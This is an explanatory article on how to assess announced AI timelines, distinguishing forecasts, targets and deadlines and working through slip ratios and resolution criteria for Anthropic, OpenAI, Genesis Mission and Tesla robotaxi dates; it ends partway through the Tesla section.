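# How reliable official AI timelines are, and how to check them

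## What an announced AI date is, and what to compare it with

An announced AI date is a date that a government or company, directly or through its leaders, publicly gives for an AI system to reach some capability or come into use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give these dates, as do ministries and presidents. Some are for a single product, and others are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Investors, regulators and planners act on these dates years before anyone can know whether they will be met.

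You can compare an announced AI date with what the people building the system expected when their leaders announced the date, and with what then happened. Both comparisons are easy to get wrong, mostly because the same words, such as "by 2030", can mean quite different things.

### Forecasts, targets and deadlines

A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen. For example, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how hype affects the governance of AI, quotes this remark.

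A target is what the speaker aims to achieve. In early 2026, Darío Gil, director of the Genesis Mission, was aiming to show a minimum viable product (a first version that is just usable) by the end of the year, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. The Genesis Mission is a US programme led by the Department of Energy to use AI in science.

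A deadline is a date by which a programme or law must deliver, and Genesis also had one. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Energy Secretary 270 days to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of the programme's computing platform for at least one national science challenge, "subject to available appropriations". This deadline was soft, because the Secretary could try, fail and still comply with its wording.

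Software engineers have dealt with the same confusion for decades. McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, separates estimates, targets and commitments, which correspond closely to forecasts, targets and deadlines. One of his targets is a version that must be ready to demonstrate at a trade show in May. He points out that a target can be desirable or even mandatory without being achievable. He also warns that executives who ask for an estimate often want a commitment, or a plan to hit a target they already have. *Learn to Estimate*, from 97 Things Every X Should Know, describes a manager who asks a programmer for an estimate in this way, without ever mentioning the target. Similarly, a journalist may ask a chief executive when she expects a system, and she may answer with the date her company is working towards, which readers then take for a forecast.

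### Capability dates and deployment dates

A capability date is when a system can first do something, and a deployment date is when the people it was meant for are using it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the human authors checked. They add a further stage, when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

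It is hard to know in advance how far apart the dates will fall. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases, but neither settles how long the gap will be for AI, because signing up for ChatGPT is a much shallower kind of use than rebuilding a factory.

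Survey forecasts can vary widely with the wording of the question. AI researchers polled in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the second question including economic deployment. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, questions this explanation because occupations are only bundles of tasks. It suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs for their own sake, or may not have thought very carefully. On either reading, quoting one date as the answer to the other question misreports the median by 69 years.

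### The probabilities behind a single date

A single date doesn't show how likely earlier or later dates are. Suppose a commuter's trip takes less than 40 minutes on half her mornings and no more than an hour on 90% of them. Her median trip time is 40 minutes, meaning a trip is equally likely to be shorter or longer than that, and she has a 90% probability of arriving within an hour. Forecasts can give the probability of an event by a certain date in the same way. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which makes 2028 his median.

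The same forecast can also produce two different dates. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave AGI (on the site's own four-part definition) a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. A headline writer could honestly use either year. In a survey, the median is usually the middle respondent's date. Half the people polled gave an earlier date and half a later one, so the median doesn't show how sure any of them was.

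Now suppose the commuter has a 95% chance of being at her desk by nine if her train runs. That is a conditional estimate. The train runs on 80% of mornings, and on the others she makes it by nine one time in ten. Her unconditional probability counts both kinds of morning:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78

An engineer's estimate is often conditional. For example, a model might have a 95% chance of passing a test by June if the chips arrive and nobody halts the training run. A press release can easily omit those conditions. A reader who then takes 95% as the overall chance overestimates it, even though nobody lied.

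Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gave a 70% chance. Judging calibration takes many outcomes, which is a serious difficulty with AGI. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that no forecast of AGI had yet resolved, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions might not carry over to long, vague ones.

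### The slip ratio

The slip ratio is the time from announcement to delivery divided by the time announced, so it can be used to compare delays on short and long projects. A product delivered on time has a ratio of 1. A six-month delay gives a ratio of 1.5 on a one-year promise but only 1.05 on a ten-year promise.

The Genesis deadline makes a convenient worked case. The order's 270 days ran out on 21 August 2026. The Department of Energy showed the platform at a summit on 22 July, a date given in the official release that EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reproduces. That was day 240:

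240 ÷ 270 = 0.89

So the department delivered about 11% early, if the demonstration counts as delivery. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a pre-recorded video that slightly disappointed some of the audience. The video showed users picking an AI model, generating a key and starting work. The director of one national laboratory said that day that his staff looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges". A lenient judge would accept this as an initial operating capability, but a strict one would want to see the platform work on one of the national challenges and would keep counting the days after July. By the strict standard, the ratio passes 1 after 21 August.

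The ratio is measured from the first announcement, because measuring from a revised one would hide the earlier delay. If a company promises a system in 12 months, promises it again at month 11 for a year later, and then delivers on the second date, its ratio is 23 ÷ 12, or about 1.9, even though it met its latest date. The ratio also covers systems that have not arrived. If 18 months have passed on a 12-month promise, the ratio is at least 1.5 and still rising, and leaving such cases out would make the average look too good.

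### Why an announced date can differ from what staff expect

Money is the motive outsiders suspect first. 80,000 Hours observes that the leaders of AI companies want to promote their work and raise funds, and a near date helps with both. Government programmes need funding too. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Gil told FedScoop in November 2026 that Genesis was making good progress and needed more investment. By then, both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft capped funding for Genesis-related work at roughly $467.8 million. Visible milestones help a programme in that position. This doesn't show that Gil timed the July demonstration for Congress, since the presidential order had fixed the window eight months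 earlier.

A date can also influence policy. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that shifting AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, and that presenting AGI as imminent supports calls for fast investment and light regulation. This argument is an interpretation of public statements. It shows who stands to gain from a near date, but not that anyone chose the date for that reason. People who want stricter rules quickly can also use a near date to support their case.

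An announced date can also influence rivals. If an established firm says a product is a year away, customers may wait for it and a smaller competitor may give up, even if the product is really three years away or will never exist. The software industry calls such products vaporware. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, who modelled product pre-announcements, quote a defence of them: an announcement made in good faith informs customers and competitors even if the firm later falls short, and a firm that lied would damage its own reputation. That defence works only if somebody notices the lie. When a date is ten years off and nobody has defined the capability, missing it does little damage to the speaker's reputation.

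Leaders also set dates to focus effort within their own organisations. The Genesis order set several, including a 60-day deadline to list at least 20 national challenges, and Gil spoke of "big milestones by month". A manager may choose a date that staff think they will probably miss, on the theory that work expands to fill the time available. Staff who know this will discount the date, but people outside who hear it second-hand may take it at face value.

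Announced dates can also be too early because of honest optimism. Suppose a builder has done ten similar jobs. One took five weeks, three took six, and the rest took seven, eight, nine, ten, eleven and twelve. He quotes six weeks in good faith because it is the most common result, but on that record he will be late six times in ten. Projects can overrun by much more than they can finish early, so anyone who gives the single most likely date tends to give one before the median. Self-selection also tends to make announced dates earlier, since people who think AGI is a century away seldom start companies to build it.

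80,000 Hours does not dismiss company leaders on these grounds, because they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. Published AI researchers have less to sell, but they have expected progress to be slower than it was. In 2022 they did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

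Some pressures make announced dates later than the private estimate, or make them come true. The most obvious is the fear of blame. Mountain Goat Software's *Separate Estimating from Committing* gives the example of a parent collecting a daughter from sports practice. If the parent asks when she will be out, she gives her honest guess. If the parent says the car will leave without her at whatever time she names, she might say 5:25, to allow for a slow watch or a queue at the showers. An official who will have to explain a missed deadline to a committee has the same reason to add a margin. McConnell likewise writes that a commitment can be more conservative than the estimate behind it.

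Targets can also come true because people move resources to meet them. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a baseline for the semiconductor industry's shared roadmaps, and firms invested to keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A company that moves half its engineers to one project may hit a date that looked unreachable when it was announced, but the engineers' previous work suffers. The company may also hit the date by delivering less. McConnell defines a commitment as a promise to deliver particular functions, at a particular quality, by a particular date. When the date is fixed, companies usually reduce the functions or the quality instead.

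### What "reliable" can mean

In the plainest sense, an official AI timeline is reliable if the system arrives by the announced date. This tests a single date, and it is the test that matters to a hospital or an army that has planned around that date.

Being right on average is a weaker standard than getting each date right. If one system arrives a year early and another a year late, the average error is zero, but both dates were wrong. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives a similar example using an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days and it rained on 105, so the totals are fairly close. But 38 of the 120 forecasts were false alarms, and it rained on 23 days when none was forecast.

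A date can also come with an accurate probability, meaning that dates given a 30% chance are met about 30% of the time. A company that gives one date a 30% chance and misses it has done nothing wrong, but a company that gives ten dates a 30% chance and meets nine of them has been far too cautious. Meteorologists reserve the word "reliability" for roughly this property. Few announced AI dates can be tested this way, because few come with a probability.

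None of these standards measures whether the speaker believed the date. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, treats that as a separate virtue called consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. He defines quality as the match between the forecast and what happened. A forecast can have either without the other. A chief executive can repeat exactly what her engineers believe and be wrong along with them, or she can announce a date that none of them believes and turn out to be right because of a breakthrough.

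Murphy's remaining kind of goodness is value, the benefit a forecast brings to someone making a decision. CAWCR gives two examples. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but has almost no use. At airports, missing a real fog is so harmful that it can make sense to forecast fog too often. A regulator preparing for a dangerous capability may likewise prefer dates that err early, while a ministry about to close an old system on the day its AI replacement is due has good reason to prefer dates that err late.

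## Turning an announcement into a claim that can be checked

To check whether a company met its date, readers first have to settle what it promised. Forecasters do this with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, including who judges and on what evidence. Companies and ministries seldom attach any to their dates, so readers have to write their own, preferably before the date arrives, while nobody knows which interpretation will favour which side.

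### A checklist for resolution criteria

1. Find the original wording. Headlines often drop a "may" or a "could", and a company may have made the same announcement in two places in different words.
2. Name the event and whose systems it covers. "AI will do X" could refer to one company's best unreleased model, to any product on sale, or to what most users have.
3. Choose the measure. It needs a threshold, and a rule for which tasks count and how often the system has to succeed at them.
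4. Infer the probability. If the speaker gave no number, work out what range the words would support, and grade the claim at both ends of it.
5. Fix the last day. "Early 2027" could end in March, April or June.
6. Name the judge. The judge needs access to the evidence and, ideally, no stake in the result. If all the evidence is inside the company, decide in advance which published figure would count.

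Three announcements, each from Anthropic or OpenAI, show how much depends on these choices. One is still open, one has passed its date, and OpenAI has declared the third met.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave the US government a date for what it calls powerful AI. The wording of that date differs between sources.

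In its 6 March submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) anticipated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic's blog post about the submission says "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and credits this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and could also take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* took the essay as an admission that Amodei had no clear timeline.

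The submission also contains a much firmer prediction, with a later date, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029.

Suppose that powerful AI arrives in September 2027. The verdict would then depend entirely on which sentence the judge had picked.

| Wording | Last day | Verdict on a September 2027 arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Essay: "as early as 2026" | None | Not wrong |
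| Submission: "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None, or 31 December 2027 if read as a window | Not wrong |
| Blog post: "late 2026 or early 2027" | 30 April or 30 June 2027 | Missed |
| Submission: "during this Administration" | 20 January 2029 | Met |

The blog post is the best version to test because it combines a firm verb with a near date. But it is unfair to present its wording as what Anthropic told the White House, because the document officials received was more cautious about the date.

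"Powerful AI" also needs a test. In the submission, Anthropic listed four properties of such systems. They would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through tasks on their own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Judges could disagree about whether a system has each property. The first, for example, is hard to test because Nobel Prize winners don't take a common exam that would allow a direct comparison.

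Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, turned Amodei's similar description into something more testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. He inferred that powerful AI could do three things:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people could;
- do virtually all the remote scientific research work at any one company, in most of the relevant fields;
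- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, so the July cut-off gives Anthropic two extra months.

These tests are sensible, but they are Greenblatt's and Anthropic could reject them. All three concern remote work, so they leave out the laboratory equipment and robots in the submission. They may also be too hard in one respect. Greenblatt concedes that Amodei might have meant a system that is smarter than any single prize-winner but lacks the variety of thinking in a large organisation. Such a system could fill any one job yet be unable to run a company's research without people. The July rule covers only the clearest kind of failure. If AI systems can run AI research by then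 but can't do most office work, a judge would have to decide whether passing one test out of three is enough.

Access to evidence is also a problem, because Anthropic predicted that the systems would exist, not that anyone outside the company could use them. This is a capability date, in the terms of the previous section. A company could meet it with an unreleased model, and its own staff would then know first. Greenblatt expects strong public evidence to follow soon afterwards, but a strict judge might keep the verdict provisional for some months after July.

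#### How likely did Anthropic think it was?

Anthropic gave no probability. Greenblatt reads "we expect" as more than 50% and "could" as something more like 25%, and he uses about 50% as a working assumption. He reads the sentence about the current administration as perhaps 80%, but with a deadline of January 2029. His own probability for powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6%, mainly because that would require much faster progress than the measured trends.

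The assumed probability determines how much a miss would count against Anthropic. If the date passes without powerful AI, Greenblatt will have given that outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic, on his assumption, 50%. The miss would then favour his judgement over Anthropic's by less than two to one:

0.94 ÷ 0.50 = 1.88

If Anthropic meant 80% for early 2027, it gave a miss only a 20% chance, and a miss would favour Greenblatt's forecast by nearly five to one. Under either assumption, one missed date would not show that Anthropic's forecasts are worthless. Greenblatt makes a similar point, though he also thinks the people who made the prediction should admit it if it fails.

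#### Milestones along the way

It is awkward to wait until mid-2027 to learn whether to prepare for powerful AI in early 2027. Greenblatt therefore worked out what someone who believed the date should expect to see before then. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes rapid AI progress in dated steps. In the scenario, a system comparable to powerful AI appears in September 2027. He judged that real progress in October 2025 had reached the scenario's June 2025, which left 27 months of the scenario to go. But only 17 months of real time remained before March 2027, so he compressed the steps:

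17 ÷ 27 = 0.63, or roughly 60% of the original time

This gave him the following schedule, which describes what AI systems can do inside a leading AI company.

| Date | What believers in the Anthropic date should see |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast, and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
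| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt's own expectation was that December 2026 would look roughly like the March 2026 row. This makes the schedule useful, because the two views lead to different predictions long before the final date. The schedule is still his guess at what Anthropic should believe, and Anthropic never adopted it. A missed milestone makes the March 2027 date less likely, but a late breakthrough could still make it right.

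The milestones also need a rule about which tasks count. Greenblatt specified engineering tasks picked at random from a company's own work. In the spring of 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that public models could already complete, about half the time, some software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The AI could easily check its own progress on these tasks and needed few new ideas. On random company tasks, the models managed only much shorter ones. Someone could therefore have ticked off the June 2026 row by March using the easy-to-check tasks, but not using random ones.

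Greenblatt admitted that he had badly underestimated how well AI would do on tasks that are easy to check. He almost doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. Anyone who quotes his 6% for early 2027 should therefore say that it dates from November 2025.

#### The latest version of the date

According to Redwood Research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company's view was still something like the early-2027 date. The sentence in Anthropic's blog post was still online in late November 2026.

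Amodei's wording has changed, however. Amodei (2026) wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed relationship between the computing power used to train a model and how capable it is. Counting from June 2026, this gives a range from June 2027 to June 2028, which barely overlaps with early 2027. The estimate is also conditional, so a judge would have to check whether the scaling laws continued before calling it wrong. Amodei did not present this as a revision, and it may not be one, because "a year or two" is loose.

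In November 2026, as the company's shares began trading, he said that a sufficiently powerful AI working with people could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade (quoted in *La IA “te necesita”*, Expansión, Mexican business press, 2026). This claim can't be checked against a calendar because the decade begins whenever the AI is powerful enough.

The early-2027 prediction is therefore still open. It can't reasonably be graded as a miss before 1 May 2027 under the blog post's wording, or before July under Greenblatt's more generous rule.

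### AI writing 90% of the code

Also in March 2025, Amodei said in an interview that AI would soon be writing 90% of the code, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He made the first claim fairly confidently but hedged the second, so it is a mistake to quote both as firm predictions. He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the main design decisions.

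The confident claim had a window of June to September 2025. Amodei gave no probability, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* infers one. If he meant that the most likely moment was around the middle of the range, at four and a half months, he might have given about a 65% chance of it happening within six months. This is a guess about how people use ranges, and someone who says "three to six months" may instead be almost certain it will happen within six.

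The bigger problem is that Amodei didn't say whose code he meant by "the code", or what counts as code. Greenblatt, who also wrote this check, compared several readings of the phrase in October 2025, about a month after the window closed.

| What "the code" covers | AI's share in October 2025, as Greenblatt saw it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | Further from 90% than at Anthropic | False |
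| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | False |
| Code merged by particular teams at Anthropic | About 90% in a minority of teams | True for those teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly true |

Merged code is code that a company has accepted into a shared code base, where other employees may use it or the company may put it into a product. Greenblatt considers merged code the most natural measure. When people ask how much code an engineer wrote, they don't usually count a command she typed once and threw away.

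Amodei defended the prediction that month in a conversation with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive. He said the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". This narrowed the claim from the whole company to part of it, but several articles reported only the stronger version. A month earlier, Amodei had put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%", a range mostly below the predicted figure.

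Greenblatt's figure of 50% also has weaknesses. It rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it. After the deadline passed, he wrote his detailed rule for what counts, having already predicted that Amodei would be wrong. But the rule is generous to Amodei, because it covers only Anthropic, where AI use was unusually heavy, and includes code that people wouldn't have bothered to write without AI.

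Anthropic's own later figure points the same way. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share was still under 90% in May 2026, then 14 months had passed on a six-month prediction, and the slip ratio on the merged-code reading was at least 2.3:

14 ÷ 6 = 2.33

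"More than 80%" could mean 91%, but the company would probably have said so if it had reached the figure its chief executive predicted. The same figure suggests that the twelve-month claim was also too early, since 80-odd per cent is not "essentially all". But Amodei said only that this "may" happen, so almost any outcome is consistent with his claim.

Amodei was wrong about the date on every reading that covers a whole company's merged code, but he was much less wrong about the direction. AI's share of merged code at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to more than four-fifths in about 15 months. A reader who dismissed the prediction as empty hype in October 2025 would have been badly surprised by the following May.

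The share of code written by AI may mislead people more than the missed date did. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would get less than twice as much done when AI writes 90% of the code, not ten times as much, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little use. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's staff reported at around that time that Claude made them only 20–40% faster, even though AI was probably already writing most of their code. An employer planning how many programmers to hire should therefore ask when a given speed-up is expected.

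### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company would have an "intern-level" assistant for AI research by September 2026 and a more capable system by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which relies on a report by Engadget. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described such dates as internal goals and warned that they might be quite wrong, so they are closer to targets than to forecasts.

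On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

"Intern-level" is much vaguer than this definition. It leaves open how long the tasks are, how often the system has to succeed and how much help it may have. At least one part of the definition, the task length, predates September. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the planned intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI therefore didn't invent the task length in September to fit the system it already had, though a sceptic might still suspect this of the rest of the definition.

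Heaven's account also calls the intern "autonomous", whereas OpenAI's September definition puts it under human direction. This difference matters more than the task length. OpenAI's reading of "intern" is reasonable, because real interns work under direction too. But a manager would expect a good intern to finish a well-defined task without someone having to step in halfway through.

OpenAI published success rates for its coding agents on tasks that researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the company grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one human intervention.

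This puts a ceiling on how well the agents did alone. Suppose they had succeeded at every single 4–8 hour task. Since more than half of those successes involved help, they would still have finished fewer than half of the tasks unaided. With a more realistic success rate, which is invented here for the example, the unaided share is lower still. If the agents succeeded at 70% of tasks and 55% of the successes involved help:

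0.70 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.315

They would then have finished about 32% of the tasks on their own. A task that takes a skilled researcher a few days is several times longer than these tasks, and OpenAI notes that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

Whether OpenAI met its intern goal therefore depends on details the goal left out. If the system only has to complete some tasks of a few days, with a researcher stepping in when needed, OpenAI's claim is plausible and the company was on time. If it has to complete most such tasks without help, the published figures don't support the claim and probably count against it. They don't quite refute it, because they cover several months of improving models, so the best system in September may have needed less help than the average, and because an intervention could be anything from a one-line reminder to rescuing a failing task.

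Much of the other evidence in the announcement measures how heavily OpenAI's staff use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A company could raise both numbers by giving agents more work, whether or not they did it well.

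Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The grade could still be right. OpenAI disclosed the intervention figure, which is the best evidence against its own claim, and called its measurement efforts preliminary. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, alongside the announcement, Pachocki published a warning about the dangers of accelerating AI progress and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. But the warning, like the sales pitch, is more persuasive if the intern exists, so neither gives OpenAI a reason to grade itself strictly.

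### Writing the criteria for March 2028

OpenAI's next date is far enough away that outsiders can write the criteria for judging it beforehand. The company now describes the goal as an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Heaven describes a full multi-agent research system by 2028. A judge using OpenAI's description could accept a modest improvement on the intern, while one using Heaven's could require something like a whole laboratory.

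A usable rule might read as follows:

- Event: an OpenAI system, released or not, completes at least half of a set of research projects that would each take a skilled researcher a month or more.
- Tasks: the judges draw the projects at random from those that OpenAI's researchers began in the previous quarter, so that nobody can pick the easy ones.
- Help: people may set the question and review the final result. The judges count every intervention in between, and a project with more than one doesn't count as complete.
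- Last day: 31 March 2028.
- Judge: three outside researchers with access to the system and its logs, whom OpenAI doesn't pay.
- No access: if OpenAI hasn't let the judges in by 30 June 2028, they record the claim as "not shown", which is different from false.

OpenAI gave no probability for this date, so a reader would have to ask for one or grade the result using assumed probabilities, such as 50% and 80%. The one-month threshold and the limit on help are arbitrary, and OpenAI could fairly object that "under human supervision" allows for more than one intervention. If it does, the judges could publish a strict verdict and a lenient one together, provided they write both rules before March 2028.

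## How AI companies' announced dates have turned out

One way to judge a company's next announced date is to check how often it met its earlier ones. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class and use its record as a starting estimate. If a company met three of its last ten dates, 30% is a sensible first guess for its chance of meeting the eleventh. Finding all ten is hard, because people collect missed dates and soon forget the others.

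### Why a list of misses has no failure rate

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 statements by 30 people, made between 1950 and 2025. All 44 are misses, since a prediction had to fail to get onto the list. To work out a failure rate, you divide the misses by all the predictions, including the ones that came true, and nobody counted those. If the same people also made 6 correct predictions, they failed 88% of the time. If they made 400, they failed 10% of the time:

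44 ÷ (44 + 6) = 0.88

44 ÷ (44 + 400) = 0.10

The list is compatible with either figure. Keenable doesn't claim a rate, and describes its list as incomplete.

The list also depends on what counts as one prediction. Keenable counts each statement separately, so Elon Musk appears six times. Counting people instead would give him the same weight as someone who was wrong once. Some of the misses are debatable. Shane Legg gave a range of probabilities, and Keenable graded only the early end of it. David Levy won his original bet about computer chess but is on the list because he lost later extensions of it.

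Only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic. But a list of expired deadlines tends to miss pessimistic forecasts, so this doesn't show that forecasters are too optimistic 95% of the time. For example, a 2020 forecast that AI would need until 2040 to write good software now looks wrong, but it would not be on the list because its deadline hasn't passed.

### An audit that includes correct predictions

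On the forum LessWrong, jessicata keeps a better record, grading AI predictions every year and including the ones that came true. Her audit of predictions about 2025 covers 11 statements. She graded one correct, one partly correct and nine false, though she qualified some of the nine with "mostly", "likely" or "close". Eight of the nine were too optimistic. The ninth was her own, made in 2023, when she doubted that language models would soon handle a certain kind of word puzzle.

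Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

jessicata calls her collection a convenience sample, meaning that she took the predictions she happened to come across. She also points out that people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. Someone who expects an uneventful year is less likely to post about it. Only two of the 11 statements came from the heads of large AI companies, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, so the audit is weak evidence about those companies' dates in particular.

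Readers disputed several entries. One asked whether Amodei's claim about AI writing 90% of the code meant lines of code, a measure jessicata had rejected because a short script can produce any number of lines. Another pointed out that his own prediction, which she had listed but not graded, ran until February 2026 and that he had given it about a 75% chance. A third objected that a research group's "century of progress in a decade" had no calendar date, because the decade would start only when transformative AI arrived. She replaced that entry.

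A commenter also argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably pass one of Marcus's tasks, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Marcus would still be right if AI could pass both that task and the reading task, which jessicata thought it could perhaps pass. The disputes changed what some predictions meant and when they expired, but not the general finding that most of the graded predictions were too optimistic.

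### A rule for choosing the dates

A fair record needs a rule for which dates to include, and the person keeping it should write the rule before looking up any outcomes. The table further down uses this one:

- The company or one of its leaders gave the date in public. Internal targets don't count.
- The date has a last day, and that day had passed by 30 November 2026. "Next month" ends on the last day of that month.
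- The company gave at least two weeks' notice.
- Each promise gets one row, measured from the first announcement. A new date for the same product doesn't start a new row.
- The case doesn't come from a list that includes only misses.
- Product releases and capability forecasts are counted separately.

The notice rule excludes dates that companies give when a product is nearly finished. In July 2026, The News International's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reported that OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 that Thursday, after a delay the month before at the US government's request. Checking only the Thursday date could have led someone to record a delayed model as on time.

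Under the rule about a last day, companies that give only vague dates can't be counted as late. In May 2025 the French company Mistral wrote at the bottom of another announcement that it was working on something "large" over "the next few weeks" (Willison, 2025). Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) dates its next Large model to 2 December 2025, almost 30 weeks later. Calling this a missed release date would be harsh, since Mistral had said only that it was working on something, but a customer who expected a large model by midsummer would still have been disappointed.

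### Tesla's driverless cars

Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised a million robotaxis, or driverless taxis, by the end of 2020. Keenable records both as missed. They stay out of the table because they come from a list of misses, but the second is still a useful measure of how far out a product date can be. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) puts Tesla's driverless registrations in Texas at 1,507 that November, about 0.15% of a million. Tesla also runs robotaxis in Florida and California, but not hundreds of thousands of them. By then 91 months had passed on a promise of 20 months:

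91 ÷ 20 = 4.55

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with safety drivers in the cars. In July, Musk said half the US population would have access to it by the end of the year. In early 2026, the Hungarian news site Origo found that the service had reached only Austin and the San Francisco area, where people were still driving the cars (*Mutatjuk, miért veszélyesek az önvezető autók!*).

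Musk also said that the whole fleet would operate without safety drivers by the end of 2025. In June 2026 Tesla announced unsupervised robotaxis across the entire Austin area, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026), but some cars there may still have had safety drivers. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) suggests that Austin made the full change only in August, when a crowdsourced tracker recorded 170 rides in two weeks, none with a safety driver. Such trackers can be wrong, because some rides that looked unsupervised earlier in the year had a connection to remote human drivers, Engadget notes. In the San Francisco area, the cars still had safety drivers in October because California required them.

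In early 2026 Tesla promised to add seven cities by the end of June. It announced service in Dallas and Houston in April, and opened small zones in Orlando and Tampa in July, a few weeks late. It had added Miami by September. Early that month, the list of cities in Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) still did not include Phoenix or Las Vegas.

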